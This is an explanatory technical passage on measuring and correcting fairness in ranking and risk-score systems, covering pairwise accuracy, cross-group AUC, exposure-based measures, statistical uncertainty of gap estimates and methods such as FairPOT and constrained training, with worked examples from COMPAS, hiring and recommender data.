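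Baker and colleagues agree that AUC alone cannot establish fairness, but say that this is true of any performance measure. They object to judging the AUC by the percentage of correct classifications. When 95% of cases are negative, a model that classifies every case as negative is 95% correct but useless. They also argue that a developer choosing among many models needs a single number to sort them by, and that a model that performs well across thresholds allows the thresholds to be adjusted later. These points are sound, although the team has a stake in the question, since Baker helped to invent ABROCA and several members have built predictive models for schools.

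These are much better arguments for using the AUC to develop a model than for using it to defend one already in use. The Department of Justice sets PATTERN's thresholds itself, so it can compare error rates at each one.

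## Pairwise fairness and exposure in ranked lists

A risk score usually ranks one population, whereas a search engine, job site or video service makes a new list for every query, meaning one user's request at one moment. An item competes only with the other items on its list, which pairwise measures handle easily by comparing items within each list. But users look mostly at the top of a list, and pairwise measures don't account for this.

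### Pairwise accuracy for one query

Beutel and colleagues adapted pairwise accuracy to a recommender system at Google, where a high score helps an item's supplier. In this setting, pairwise accuracy is the chance that a clicked item outranks an unclicked candidate for the same query. A fixed threshold would mean little, because an item with a 60% predicted chance of a click may come first on one list and tenth on another.

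Clicks alone would reward clickbait, so the comparison also accounts for what users do after clicking, such as how long they stay or whether they buy anything. *Pairwise fairness* requires clicked items from both groups to have the same pairwise accuracy at each level of engagement.

This overall figure can hide how a group loses out. Beutel and colleagues give two lists of six items, three from group A and three from group B, with one click on each list:

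| List, from the top | Clicked item | Accuracy against all others | Against its own group | Against the other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₂, A₃, B₁, A₁, B₂, B₃ | A₁ | 2/5 | 0/2 | 2/3 |
| A₁, A₂, A₃, B₁, B₂, B₃ | B₁ | 2/5 | 2/2 | 0/3 |

The clicked item comes fourth in both lists, but in the second, every item from B ranks below every item from A, even though the user wanted one from B. Beutel and colleagues therefore separately report accuracy within groups (*intra-group*) and between groups (*inter-group*). These correspond to the within-group AUC and the xAUC, except that both items in a pair must come from the same query.

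They also prove that pairwise fairness gives clicked items from both groups the same expected position, if engagement is equal. On a list of n items with one click, the clicked item's position is

n − (n − 1) × pairwise accuracy

which is 6 − 5 × 2/5 = 4 for both lists above. Equal accuracy therefore means equal average position, as long as the lists are equally long. The proof treats length as unrelated to group, which may not hold in practice. An accuracy of 2/5 puts a clicked item fourth on a list of six but 61st on a list of 101, so a group whose items mostly compete on long lists could have equal accuracy and much worse positions.

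### A test on a live system

Click records are a poor guide to what users prefer, because users can click only on what the system shows them and are more likely to click on items near the top. Beutel and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on a small share of queries. They picked two candidates at random, put them in positions two and three in random order, and recorded which one the user clicked, if either. The experiment measures only the ranking stage, so it would not reveal whether an earlier stage had wrongly left a group's items out of the candidates.

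Google compared a sensitive subgroup, about 0.2% of all items, with the rest. It published only the ratio between the two groups' pairwise accuracies, not the accuracies themselves. Accuracy for items outside the subgroup was 8.3% higher overall, 14.9% higher for pairs within the same group and 35.6% higher for pairs from different groups.

It seems odd that the overall advantage is smaller than both of its parts. The likely reason is that nearly all of an item's competitors come from outside the subgroup, whichever group the item itself belongs to. The overall figure then mostly compares two different kinds of pair. If the subgroup's accuracy against other items were 0.60, for instance, the published ratios would imply roughly these values:

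| Clicked item | Against items outside the subgroup | Against subgroup items |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the subgroup | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| In the subgroup | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The overall comparison, about 0.65 against 0.60, barely shows the contrast between 0.81 and 0.60. This fits another finding, that the model ordered pairs more accurately when a clicked item from outside the subgroup was compared with a subgroup item than when it was compared with another item from outside. The model was apparently using group differences to rank subgroup items lower.

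The gap within groups mattered less. Subgroup items resembled one another, which made them harder to order. When Beutel and colleagues removed pairs of very similar items, no meaningful difference remained.

They then retrained the model with a penalty, calculated from the pairs in the experimental data. The penalty grows if the margin by which the clicked item's score exceeds the unclicked item's is correlated with the clicked item's group. The advantage between groups fell from 35.6% to 2.6%, and the overall advantage fell from 8.3% to 2.5%. The advantage within groups, which the penalty did not target, was 16.7%.

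The original model may have been unfair, or users may simply have wanted the subgroup's items less. When users saw a subgroup item next to another item, they clicked the subgroup item less often, except at the highest level of engagement, where the choice was nearly even. The original model put subgroup items first about as often as users chose them, and the retrained model put them first more often than users chose them. The dispute over base rates therefore also arises in a working product, and Beutel and colleagues connect it to their proof that calibration does not guarantee pairwise fairness. They considered the result a reasonable trade-off. Total engagement did not change in most live tests, though a subgroup this small could hardly have changed it.

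### A matrix of accuracies

With more than two groups, Narasimhan and colleagues arrange the figures in a matrix. The row gives the group of the better item, the column gives the group of the worse one, and each entry is the share of such pairs that the model orders correctly. For the hiring tool with sixteen applicants, the matrix is:

| Better applicant from | Worse applicant from A | Worse applicant from B |
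|---|---|---|
| Group A | 13/16 | 15/16 |
| Group B | 9/16 | 13/16 |

The diagonal entries of the matrix are the within-group AUCs, and the other entries are the xAUCs. *Pairwise equal opportunity* requires all entries to be equal. Since that is seldom possible, a developer can instead limit the difference between the largest and smallest entries, say to 0.1, or try to maximize the smallest entry. Classifiers have separate criteria for true positive rates alone and for both error rates. Pairwise comparisons don't need this distinction, because ordering a pair correctly both promotes the better item and demotes the worse one.

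*Pairwise statistical parity* does not use outcomes. It requires a random item from one group to outrank a random item from the other exactly half the time. The hiring tool fails this criterion because the applicant from Group A outranks the applicant from Group B in 48 of 64 pairs.

Narasimhan and colleagues illustrate the difference between parity and equal opportunity with a list of restaurants for students, who prefer cheap ones. Parity requires French restaurants to outrank Mexican ones as often as the reverse. Equal opportunity requires cheap French restaurants to outrank expensive Mexican ones as often as cheap Mexican restaurants outrank expensive French ones. If most of the cheap restaurants in town are Mexican, a list that serves students perfectly, with every cheap restaurant above every expensive one, will satisfy equal opportunity but not parity.

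Parity ignores outcomes, which is a serious weakness when the outcomes are reliable. Narasimhan and colleagues suggest parity when outcomes are unreliable, either because the groups are too different to compare or because the raters lack the expertise to compare them.

### Age without age bands

Some attributes, such as age, do not divide naturally into groups. Kallus and Zhou split the German borrowers at age 25, which puts a borrower of 26 in the same group as one of 70. Narasimhan and colleagues avoid the split by sorting pairs according to which person is older. Their criterion requires the score to be as accurate on pairs where the older person has the better outcome as on pairs where the younger one does.

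Suppose borrowers aged 22 and 41 repay, with scores of 50 and 70, and borrowers aged 30 and 58 default, with scores of 60 and 40. Of the four repayer-defaulter pairs, the repayer is older in one (41 against 30), and the score orders that pair correctly. The repayer is younger in the other three, and the score orders two of them correctly. The accuracy is 1 when the repayer is older and 2/3 when the repayer is younger, which in a large sample would suggest that the score favors older borrowers.

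Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Bubble Sort*, extend statistical parity in the same way. Their measure is based on Kendall's correlation, which for age is the share of pairs in which the older person ranks higher minus the share in which the younger person does. A ranking is fair if this correlation is close to zero. Their algorithm adjusts a ranking by swapping adjacent people until the correlation is small enough. Each swap reverses only one pair, so the algorithm reaches the target with the fewest reversals. On four real datasets, its rankings stayed closer to the originals than those of methods that first divide the attribute into bands.

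Both versions can miss a bias that changes direction with age. A lender that marks down the youngest and the oldest borrowers equally could pass, because the two effects cancel. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge this for their measure, and also warn that a ranking can satisfy the measure without giving people equal exposure or a proportional share of the top places.

### Exposure

The *exposure* of an item is the attention it receives because of its position. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, treat exposure as a scarce resource that a ranking hands out, and their fairness criteria concern how much each group gets. They give position j the weight

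v(j) = 1 / log₂(1 + j)

so the first six positions have weights of 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43, 0.39 and 0.36. This curve is a convention in search research, and they recommend replacing it with measured attention where possible.

Their main example is a site that shows employers six applicants for a software job. Each applicant's relevance is the share of employers who would find that person suitable. The three men have relevances of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance puts all the men first. Their average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39, so a difference of 0.03 in average relevance costs the women 45% of the men's exposure. (The paper says 30%, which does not match its own weights.)

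A single list often cannot divide exposure fairly, because somebody has to come first. Singh and Joachims therefore let the site show different lists to different employers, and they calculate how often to show each one so that employers lose as little as possible. They consider three goals:

- Both groups have the same average exposure.
- Each group's exposure is proportional to its average relevance.
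- Each group's clicks are proportional to its average relevance.

In a nearly identical example, equal exposure made the lists only about 0.4% less useful to employers. But equal exposure ignores relevance, just as pairwise statistical parity does. If the women's relevances were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the site would still show the same mixture of lists, and about half the applicants would be unsuitable. Goals based on relevance avoid this problem but require good estimates of relevance.

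### Lists on which the measures disagree

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness*, object that pairwise measures do not account for the extra attention that top items receive. The formula for expected position shows why. On a list of n items, the item in position j outranks a share (n − j)/(n − 1) of the others. Pairwise measures therefore imply a weight that falls by the same amount at every step, so moving from first to second reduces an item's weight as much as moving from fifth to sixth. With the logarithmic weights, the first of these reductions is twelve times as large as the second.

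Consider a list of eight items on which the user finds the first four useful and the last four useless:

A, B, B, A | B, A, A, B

Every useful item outranks every useless one, so all four entries in the accuracy matrix are 1. Items from A outrank items from B in 8 of 16 pairs, so the list satisfies pairwise statistical parity. Each group's useful items have an average position of 2.5, but with logarithmic weights, A's useful items get 27% more exposure than B's.

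Other assumptions about attention change the result:

| How attention falls with position | A's useful items, average exposure | B's useful items, average exposure |
|---|---|---|
| By equal steps, from 1 to 0 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Logarithmically | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| By half at every step | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Logarithmically, but nobody looks beyond third place | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Everyone looks at the first two places only | 0.50 | 0.50 |

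An exposure measure can favor A, B or neither on the same list, depending on how far down users look. So the objection to pairwise measures is sound, but an auditor who switches to exposure needs evidence about users' attention rather than a default curve.

Average exposure can also hide the fact that one of a group's useful items is ranked very low. For example, a list of 198 items might have useful items from A in first and last place, useful items from B in second and third, and useless items in the other 194 places. With logarithmic weights, the two groups have the same average exposure, 0.57, because A's first place makes up for its last. Their pairwise accuracy differs, at 1/2 for A and 1 for B.

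Giving every step down the list equal weight is also right for some uses. Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026), in *Scoring Is Not Enough*, give the example of inspectors who visit sites in order of risk and fix what they find. If every visit takes the same time, each step down the list adds the same delay. Pairwise measures suit a queue like this, in which everybody gets served eventually, but they suit a page of search results less well, because most users never reach the bottom.

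Fabris, Silvello and colleagues (2023) offer another defence of pairwise fairness, arguing that it can capture how dissatisfied suppliers are with a ranking, as opposed to how much attention they get from it. A seller who sees a worse product listed above their own may feel cheated even on page ten of the results. But Fabris and colleagues also found several limitations in existing pairwise measures and proposed a new one that accounts for browsing behaviour.

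### Measures for the top of the list

When only the first K places matter, as with interviews or emergency aid, Zhang and colleagues count exposure only within those places. They divide each group's total exposure by the number of items it has in the whole list, so a group with many items but few top places has low average exposure.

One measure of exposure uses items' scores rather than their positions. An item's share is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials for the whole list. This makes the measure smooth enough to train on, but doubtful for audits, because the shares can change even when users see the same list. For example, two items that score 1 and 0 get 73% and 27% of the exposure, but doubling both scores changes this to 88% and 12%.

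If every item in the top K gets the same benefit, the cutoff after place K acts as a threshold that varies from list to list, so the usual error rates can be applied. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) uses this approach to test software that ranks job applicants. It checks whether candidates stay in the top K when the tester changes demographic details, applies the four-fifths rule to the results, and compares equally qualified candidates' chances of reaching the top K.

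### Comparing the measures on real lists

The choice of measure can affect which systems appear fairer. Raj and Ekstrand (2020), in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, compared measures on academic search engines and on four algorithms that recommended books to 5,000 Goodreads users, where the protected group was female authors. The measures ordered the systems differently, and two measures that agreed on one dataset often disagreed on another. Chance could account for part of this disagreement, because some of the comparisons included only four or five systems.

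Most of the measures weight exposure by position and differ mainly in what they compare it with. Pairwise accuracy was the exception, with no way to include position. It was also harder to calculate because it requires the system's scores for lower-ranked items, and published lists contain only the top results. For Goodreads, Raj and Ekstrand could run the algorithms themselves, so they compared each book a user had read with 10,000 books the user had not rated. They could not calculate it for the search engines because they had neither the scores nor the full rankings, which outside auditors will often lack too.

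Some exposure measures divide one group's exposure by the other's. This ratio becomes infinite or undefined if a group has no relevant items on a list, which happens often in real searches. For systems that produce many lists, Raj and Ekstrand prefer *expected exposure loss*, which compares each group's exposure with the exposure it would get if the system put the most relevant items first and shuffled equally relevant ones at random. On the eight-item list above, shuffling would give each useful item an average exposure of 0.64, so by this measure A's items get too much exposure and B's too little.

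### Whether sorting by a score is enough

Singh, Kash and Ohannessian prove that improving a score is not always enough to produce fair lists. Each item is scored separately, but a group's exposure depends on which other items are on the list. Pairwise and exposure measures are both commonly used to train better scores, on the assumption that a good enough score will make the lists fair.

Suppose all items are equally relevant, and one list has one item from A and two from B. With logarithmic weights, the possible orders are:

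| Order | A's average exposure | B's average exposure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, B | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| B, A, B | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| B, B, A | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.32 |

A score that depends only on relevance and group must put A's items above B's or below them, so it cannot produce the fairest order, B, A, B. For this list, the better of the two possible orders puts B's items first, but for a list with two items from A and one from B, putting A's first would be better. No fixed score is therefore best for both lists, however much data the developer has.

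The theorem does not cover some weightings, including weights that fall in equal steps, which are the weights that pairwise measures imply. In this example, sorting by a score still leaves a gap under those weights. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, the order B, A, B has no gap, but both orders that a score can produce have a gap of 0.75.

Random scores help only under some definitions of fairness. If the system shuffles the three items every time, the gap averages 0.29 per list, more than twice the smallest possible. If an auditor instead averages each group's exposure over many showings before comparing them, as Singh and Joachims do, shuffling removes the gap. Singh and colleagues report that sorting can also fall short when they measure fairness across many queries, though their main results concern one list at a time.

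As an alternative, they estimate relevance first and then build each list from the top down, choosing at each step between the best remaining item from each group. One version keeps the four most promising partial lists as it goes. On artificial data with lists of eight, it came close to the best trade-offs that an exhaustive search could find, while the best possible scores fell well short. On lists of ten defendants from the COMPAS data, it did at least as well as a trained scoring model at every balance of usefulness and fairness, and clearly better at some. (That test took COMPAS's own violence score as the truth, so it shows how well the methods reorder a list and not how well they predict violence.)

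Building lists this way requires a group label for every item each time. Beutel and colleagues had labels for only a small share of their items, so they changed how the score was trained instead.

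## Estimating the gaps from data

Almost every measured gap in the audits above comes from a sample, and another sample would have given a somewhat different figure. An auditor who finds a gap therefore needs to know how large a gap chance alone could produce. The auditor may also lack data on outcomes or group membership because nobody recorded it.

### From pairs to a confidence interval

An auditor estimates a within-group or cross-group AUC by counting pairs in the sample, as in the small examples above, with ties counting half. Kallus and Zhou leave ties out of their sample formula, which would matter for a score with only ten values. Sorting everyone by score gives the same count without comparing every pair.

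The pairs are not independent, because each person appears in many of them. In the hiring example, the good applicant from Group B who scored 0.10 is in four of the seven misranked pairs that result in the xAUC of 9/16. If that applicant had scored 0.60, the xAUC would have been 12/16.

The usual remedy is a method that DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson published in 1988. For each positive, the auditor calculates the share of negatives who score lower, and for each negative, the share of positives who score higher. If V₊ and V₋ are the sample variances of these two sets of shares, and there are m positives and n negatives, then

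standard error ≈ √(V₊/m + V₋/n)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. In the hiring example, the shares are 3/4, 3/4, 3/4 and 0 for the positives and the same for the negatives. Both variances are 0.141, so the standard error is 0.27 and the interval runs from 0.04 to 1.08, which exceeds the maximum AUC of 1. The method is an approximation for large samples, and four people in each cell are far too few. Treating the 16 pairs as independent would give a standard error of 0.12, less than half as large.

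xAUC(a,b) and xAUC(b,a) have no people in common, so the standard error of the gap between them is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The same formula works for the gap between two within-group AUCs. Comparing AUC(a) with xAUC(a,b) is harder because both use group a's positives, but DeLong's method also covers that case.

### The smaller count sets the limit

Suppose the scores are normally distributed with equal spread and the true AUC is 0.76. V₊ and V₋ are then both about 0.056.

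| Positives | Negatives | Pairs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 0.047 |
| 50 | 500 | 25,000 | 0.035 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 250,000 | 0.034 |
| 500 | 500 | 250,000 | 0.015 |

With 50 positives, the standard error stays at or above 0.033 however many negatives there are. The last two rows have the same number of pairs, but the balanced sample is more than twice as precise.

Kallus and Zhou's standard errors show the same pattern. The intervals in the last column of the table below combine the standard errors of the two xAUCs as if the xAUCs were independent.

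| Data | People tested | Standard errors of the two xAUCs | xAUC gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, black and white | 1,850 | 0.023, 0.018 | −0.21 (−0.27 to −0.15) |
| Framingham, men and women | 1,400 | 0.013, 0.020 | 0.06 (0.01 to 0.10) |
| German credit, under 25 and older | 300 | 0.048, 0.031 | −0.09 (−0.21 to 0.02) |
| Adult, black and white | 9,050 | 0.010, 0.004 | −0.08 (−0.10 to −0.06) |

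The gaps for COMPAS and Adult are far too large to be due to chance. The Framingham gap is only just distinguishable from zero, and the German gap is not distinguishable from zero. In the Adult data, the figure that depends on black high earners is less precise, presumably because there are few of them even in a test set of 9,050. DeLong's method treats the score as fixed, so it leaves out the variation that would come from training the model on different people.

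### Subgroups too small to test

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an audit procedure for clinical risk models on artificial patients, so they knew which disparities were real. They simulated 16 diseases with 12,000 patients each and grouped the patients by 15 characteristics, such as insurance, income and race. Their main measure was the equalized-odds difference, which is the gap between two groups in true positive rate or in false positive rate, whichever is larger.

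They estimate that detecting a true difference of 0.05 80% of the time takes about 8,000 people per group. (In their simulation, the detection rate was 73% at that size and 88% at 12,000, so the real requirement is probably nearer 10,000.) None of their 78 subgroups was that large, and the median subgroup had 308 test patients.

For each characteristic, they therefore used the number of positives in the smallest subgroup to calculate the smallest difference the audit could reliably detect. Differences by age averaged 0.11 and were not statistically significant for any disease. But the smallest age group had only about 30 positives, so the smallest detectable difference was 0.33, and the audit could not show whether the model was fair by age. The average difference was larger by race (0.27) than by food security (0.19), but differences by race were significant for 11 diseases, compared with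 all 16 for food security. The smallest racial group had about nine positives, and the smaller food-security group had 123.

These minimums are rough. Twelve characteristics had average differences below their minimums, yet the differences for seven of them were significant for every disease. The minimums are still a useful warning against ranking groups by raw gaps. The largest difference, 0.70, was for combinations of race and insurance, where the smallest subgroup had about three positives.

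Roy and colleagues found much smaller AUC gaps than equalized-odds differences. For diabetes, with patients grouped by insurance, the AUC gap was roughly 0.10 and the equalized-odds difference roughly 0.55. The fault they simulated probably explains most of this. They inflated some of the model's inputs for disadvantaged patients, which shifts the whole group's scores but hardly changes within-group AUCs. They did not calculate cross-group AUCs.

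### Why chance inflates ABROCA

Sampling error makes a signed AUC gap too high about as often as too low. ABROCA measures the area between two groups' ROC curves regardless of which curve is higher, so when the true curves are identical, sampling error can only raise it above zero.

*ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* reports simulations in which both groups had the same true ROC curve (AUC 0.8), so the true ABROCA was zero. The median estimate was 0.08 with 100 people in the test set, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. In the smallest test sets, the middle 95% of estimates started at 0.03, so an auditor who read that range as a confidence interval would conclude that a fair model was biased. The distribution of estimates also has a long upper tail, which grows when one group or one outcome is rare.

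No standard distribution fits ABROCA estimates well, so *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025) proposes a randomization test. The auditor shuffles the group labels many times, recalculates ABROCA each time and counts how often the result exceeds the value from the real labels.

With balanced data and 1,000 people in the test set, this test had an 80% chance of detecting a bias only if the groups' true AUCs differed by 0.1 or more. For a difference of 0.05, even 2,000 people were not enough to reach that 80% chance. When 90% of people belonged to one group, or 90% had the same outcome, 2,000 were too few even for a difference of 0.1. With both imbalances, the smallest combination of group and outcome has only about 20 of the 2,000 people.

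For gaps of this kind, comparing the two AUCs directly works about as well. With 250 positives and 250 negatives in each group, and true AUCs of 0.8 and 0.7, DeLong's standard error for the difference is about 0.03, so an auditor would detect the gap roughly nine times in ten. ABROCA's advantage is in detecting curves that cross, but neither set of simulations included crossing true curves.

Shuffling group labels across everyone is also a problem when base rates differ, because each artificial group ends up with roughly the overall base rate. A group with few positives then gets more of them, so its shuffled curves are less noisy than its real one and chance gaps look significant too often. Roy and colleagues avoid this in their test by shuffling group labels separately among positives and among negatives.

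### Outcomes that take time

Many medical scores predict when something will happen, and some patients leave a study before anyone knows. Statisticians call their records *censored*. Wang and colleagues call their version of the xAUC for such data the *group-conditional concordance index*:

xCI(a,b) = Pr(Rᵢ > Rⱼ | Tᵢ < Tⱼ, i in group a, j in group b)

Here R is the predicted risk and T is the time of the event. Setting b = a gives the within-group version. Like the overall AUC, the ordinary concordance index, which ignores groups, is a weighted average of all these figures. Each figure is weighted by its share of the usable pairs, meaning those in which the auditor knows who had the event first.

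More people have left the study by the later years, so late events drop out of the usable pairs more often than early ones. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues give each pair the weight

1 / (Kₐ(t) · K_b(t))

where t is the time of the earlier event and K is the chance that a member of the group has not left by then. If that chance is 80% for men and 50% for women at year five, a pair with its earlier event at that point counts 2.5 times. Wang and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows, as long as leaving is unrelated to health and to the score within each group. If the sickest patients tend to leave, the correction fails.

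In both of their main tests, a high score may lead to preventive care.

| Prediction | Groups | Within-group figures | Correct when the first group's patient has the event first | Correct when the second group's does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke within ten years, standard survival model | black, white | 0.718, 0.754 | 0.835 | 0.622 |
| Cardiovascular disease, PREVENT equation | men, women | 0.745, 0.825 | 0.815 | 0.755 |

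The stroke data came from three long-running American studies. Two other types of model had similar cross-group gaps (0.18 and 0.23). White patients who had an early stroke often ranked below black patients who had a later one or none, but a difference in stroke rates could produce such a gap even in an accurate model. PREVENT, tested on about 20,000 patients, was more accurate among women than among men, but its cross-group gap of 0.06 favored men. The results have no confidence intervals, so it is hard to know how seriously to take that gap.

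Wang and colleagues also examined whether leaving sex out of a model removes the gap between men and women. In the original Minnesota data, omitting sex reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.01. When the blood measurements were altered to partly reveal a patient's sex, omitting it reduced the gap only to 0.31.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

A lender learns even less about whether a refused borrower would have repaid than a researcher learns about a censored patient's outcome, and a court learns just as little about whether a defendant it detains would have reoffended if released.

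Suppose the employer in the hiring example accepts everyone who scores above 0.5 and later audits the tool. The employer knows how the eight people it hired performed, and it can either ignore the eight it rejected or assume they would all have performed badly.

| | All sixteen outcomes known | Rejected applicants ignored | Rejected applicants counted as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC(A) and AUC(B) | 0.81 each | 1 each | 1 each |
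| xAUC(A,B) | 0.94 | 1 | 1 |
| xAUC(B,A) | 0.56 | 0 | 0.80 |
| xAUC gap | 0.38 | 1 | 0.20 |

Ignoring the rejected applicants makes the estimated gap far too large, while counting them as bad outcomes makes it too small. Both methods make the tool look perfect within each group. A larger sample would not help, because the error comes from which applicants are missing.

Weighting can sometimes correct for selection, as it does for censoring. Each person with a known outcome gets a weight equal to the inverse of their chance of having been accepted. This works only if everyone had some chance of acceptance, and here nobody who scored below 0.5 did. If the employer hired one in ten of those applicants at random, each person hired would get a weight of ten. The estimate would then depend heavily on a few people, so its confidence interval would be wide. Where random acceptance is not an option,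 as is often the case in court, the auditor can still report how the gap changes under different assumptions about the missing outcomes.

### Groups that are unknown or private

About 6% of LinkedIn's American members have told the company their race or ethnicity. For the others, Osoba and colleagues use surname and location to estimate the probability of belonging to each of six categories. They count everyone towards every group in proportion to these probabilities and never assign a member to one category. In one version of their planned AUC test, the system draws pairs of one positive and one negative and weights each pair by the product of the two people's probabilities of belonging to the group.

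Uncertain membership blurs the differences between groups. Suppose two groups have true AUCs of 0.80 and 0.70, both xAUCs are 0.75, and the groups have equal numbers of positives and of negatives. If the system gives everyone an 80% chance of belonging to their actual group, the first group's figure is 64% its own pairs, 32% mixed pairs and 4% the other group's pairs. The estimates are 0.78 and 0.72, so a gap of 0.10 shrinks to 0.06. (Training a fairer model with unreliable group labels raises further problems.)

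The system also keeps the data apart. One team holds the scores and outcomes, and another holds the race probabilities. They match their records through doubly encrypted member numbers and would calculate a group's AUC as follows:

1. The product team checks whether the positive outscores the negative in each pair, and encrypts the answer as 1 or 0.
2. The testing team multiplies the encrypted answers by the pairs' weights and adds them up. The encryption method allows this without decrypting anything.
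3. The testing team multiplies this total and the total weight by the same random number and sends both back.
4. The product team decrypts the two totals and divides one by the other. The random number cancels, leaving the AUC.

Neither team sees a member's identity, race probabilities and outcome together. Encryption itself reduces accuracy only slightly. When Osoba and colleagues tried a different ranking measure on artificial data, the encrypted results were within 0.0003 of the true values.

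To compute confidence intervals, the system resamples the data with replacement 1,000 times and recalculates the measure each time. For the AUC test, it would need to resample people rather than pairs, unless few people appear in more than one pair. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals do not account for errors in the race estimates.

LinkedIn treats a disparity as significant only if the groups' confidence intervals do not overlap. For two groups with equal standard errors and 95% intervals, the difference must be about 2.8 times its standard error, instead of the usual 1.96. This rule would miss about half the time a true gap that an ordinary test would detect 80% of the time. Some strictness is reasonable because six groups allow 15 comparisons. But the strict rule and the blurred groups both make real gaps harder to find, so LinkedIn's finding of no significant difference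 in the quality of members' recommendations is only modest evidence that the quality is equal.

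## What equalizing ranking accuracy costs

A developer who wants to close a ranking gap can change one group's scores after training or build the criterion into training. Researchers usually report the resulting loss of accuracy as a fall in overall AUC. That figure doesn't show who moves down the ranking, which matters at least as much to the people affected.

Some gaps can be closed without lowering the overall AUC. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, adding 0.2 to every score in group b removed the gap and slightly raised the overall AUC. But if each score already equals the person's true chance of being positive, the overall AUC is as high as it can be, and moving anyone ahead of a person with a higher chance lowers it.

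### Changing one group's scores after training

In an appendix, Kallus and Zhou replace each score x in the group with the lower xAUC by

h(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(αx + β))

They fix β at −2 and choose the α between 0 and 5 that brings the two xAUCs closest together. The function increases with x, so the within-group AUC stays the same. The other group keeps its scores.

In the COMPAS model, a higher score means a greater chance of not reoffending. With the best α, 4.70, the adjustment raises a black defendant's score from 0.50 to 0.59, or from 0.20 to 0.26.

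| Data | xAUCs before | Both xAUCs after | Overall AUC before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.604, 0.813 | about 0.72 | 0.743, 0.730 |
| Framingham | 0.795, 0.737 | about 0.76 | 0.771, 0.772 |
| German credit | 0.708, 0.802 | about 0.76 | 0.798, 0.779 |
| Adult | 0.865, 0.944 | about 0.90 | 0.905, 0.902 |

The overall AUC never falls by more than 0.02. On COMPAS, the higher xAUC falls by about 0.10, so the model more often ranks white non-reoffenders above black reoffenders. The adjustment also worsens calibration. Because the original score was well calibrated, about 50% of black defendants with an adjusted score of 0.59 would reoffend, and about 41% of white defendants with that score. A judge who read the score as a probability would overestimate the risk for both groups.

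Kallus and Zhou also analyse an adjustment that gives both groups the same true positive rate at every threshold. It changes group b's scores until the positives in both groups have the same score distribution. Positives from the two groups are then interchangeable, so xAUC(a,b) equals AUC(b) and xAUC(b,a) equals AUC(a). The remaining xAUC gap is the difference between the within-group AUCs. On the COMPAS data, the adjustment would shrink the gap from 0.21 to about 0.04.

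### Moving only some of the scores

*FairPOT* changes the scores of only the top share λ of one group, b, and the developer chooses λ. It uses optimal transport, a technique for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. For scores, this means matching ranks, so the highest scorer in group b gets the highest score in group a, the second highest scorer gets the second highest score, and so on. If the groups differ in size, some people get an average of several scores.

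The hiring tool with sixteen applicants shows the effect:

| Share of Group B moved | xAUC(A,B) | xAUC(B,A) | Overall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15/16 | 9/16 | 0.78 |
| Top half | 15/16 | 12/16 | 0.83 |
| Everyone | 13/16 | 13/16 | 0.81 |

Moving the top half of Group B up puts its three strongest applicants above all of Group A's bad ones and adds no mistakes. Moving everyone in Group B up closes the gap, but it also puts two more of Group B's bad applicants above Group A's weakest good one.

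*FairPOT* reports tests on artificial data, bank customers, COMPAS and 43,945 clinical records used to predict autism diagnoses. On the first three, the method kept a higher AUC than three rival methods, including the logistic change above, at every gap size. On the autism data, a rival that fully aligned both groups reached a smaller gap but lost much more accuracy. These comparisons include only the λ values that performed best on the test data. Some other values made both the AUC and the gap worse, so a developer who has to choose λ beforehand may get worse results.

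A second version changes only the top of the ranking, such as the top tenth of the autism scores, and it often improved both accuracy and fairness there. But it first trains a new model for that part of the list. On the autism data, the new model alone raised the partial AUC from 0.633 to 0.749, so the fairness step probably contributed little to the gain in accuracy.

A more basic problem with the COMPAS test is that the method generally raises women's scores, and a high score can harm the person who receives it. A positive in this test is someone who reoffends. The method treats women as disadvantaged because the model ranks women who reoffend above men who do not less often than it ranks men who reoffend above women who do not. It then moves women's scores towards men's. Yet 36% of the women in the data reoffended, compared with 47% of the men, and COMPAS's own scores already overstated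 women's risk relative to men's. The adjustment can therefore harm women who will not reoffend.

Moving the men's scores towards the women's, rather than the reverse, gave almost the same AUCs and gaps. At a fixed detention threshold, though, moving the women's scores would detain more women, while moving the men's would detain fewer men.

### Building the criterion into training

Narasimhan and colleagues let the developer set the largest acceptable difference between pairwise accuracies, such as 0.01, and then maximize the AUC within that limit. Training works like a game between two players:

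1. One player adjusts the model to improve a weighted mix of accuracy and fairness.
2. The other increases the weight on any limit that the model exceeds.
3. They repeat this many times.

The first player uses a smooth approximation of the pair counts, because a tiny change in the scores usually reverses no pairs and so doesn't show which way to adjust them. The second player uses the actual counts. Training produces a random mixture of a few models from different stages, and the mixture meets the limit only on average. Two people with identical files could therefore get different scores, depending on which model the system draws.

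| Task | Groups compared | AUC without, with limit | Gap without, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated lists | two artificial groups | 0.92, 0.86 | 0.28, 0.01 |
| Matching businesses to searches | chains, other businesses | 0.70, 0.68 | 0.06, 0.00 |
| Finding toxic Wikipedia comments | with and without "gay" | 0.97, 0.96 | 0.10, 0.01 |
| Finding experts | women, men | 0.53, 0.54 | 0.96, 0.10 |
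| Finding high-crime communities | by share of black residents | 0.93, 0.81 | 0.18, 0.04 |

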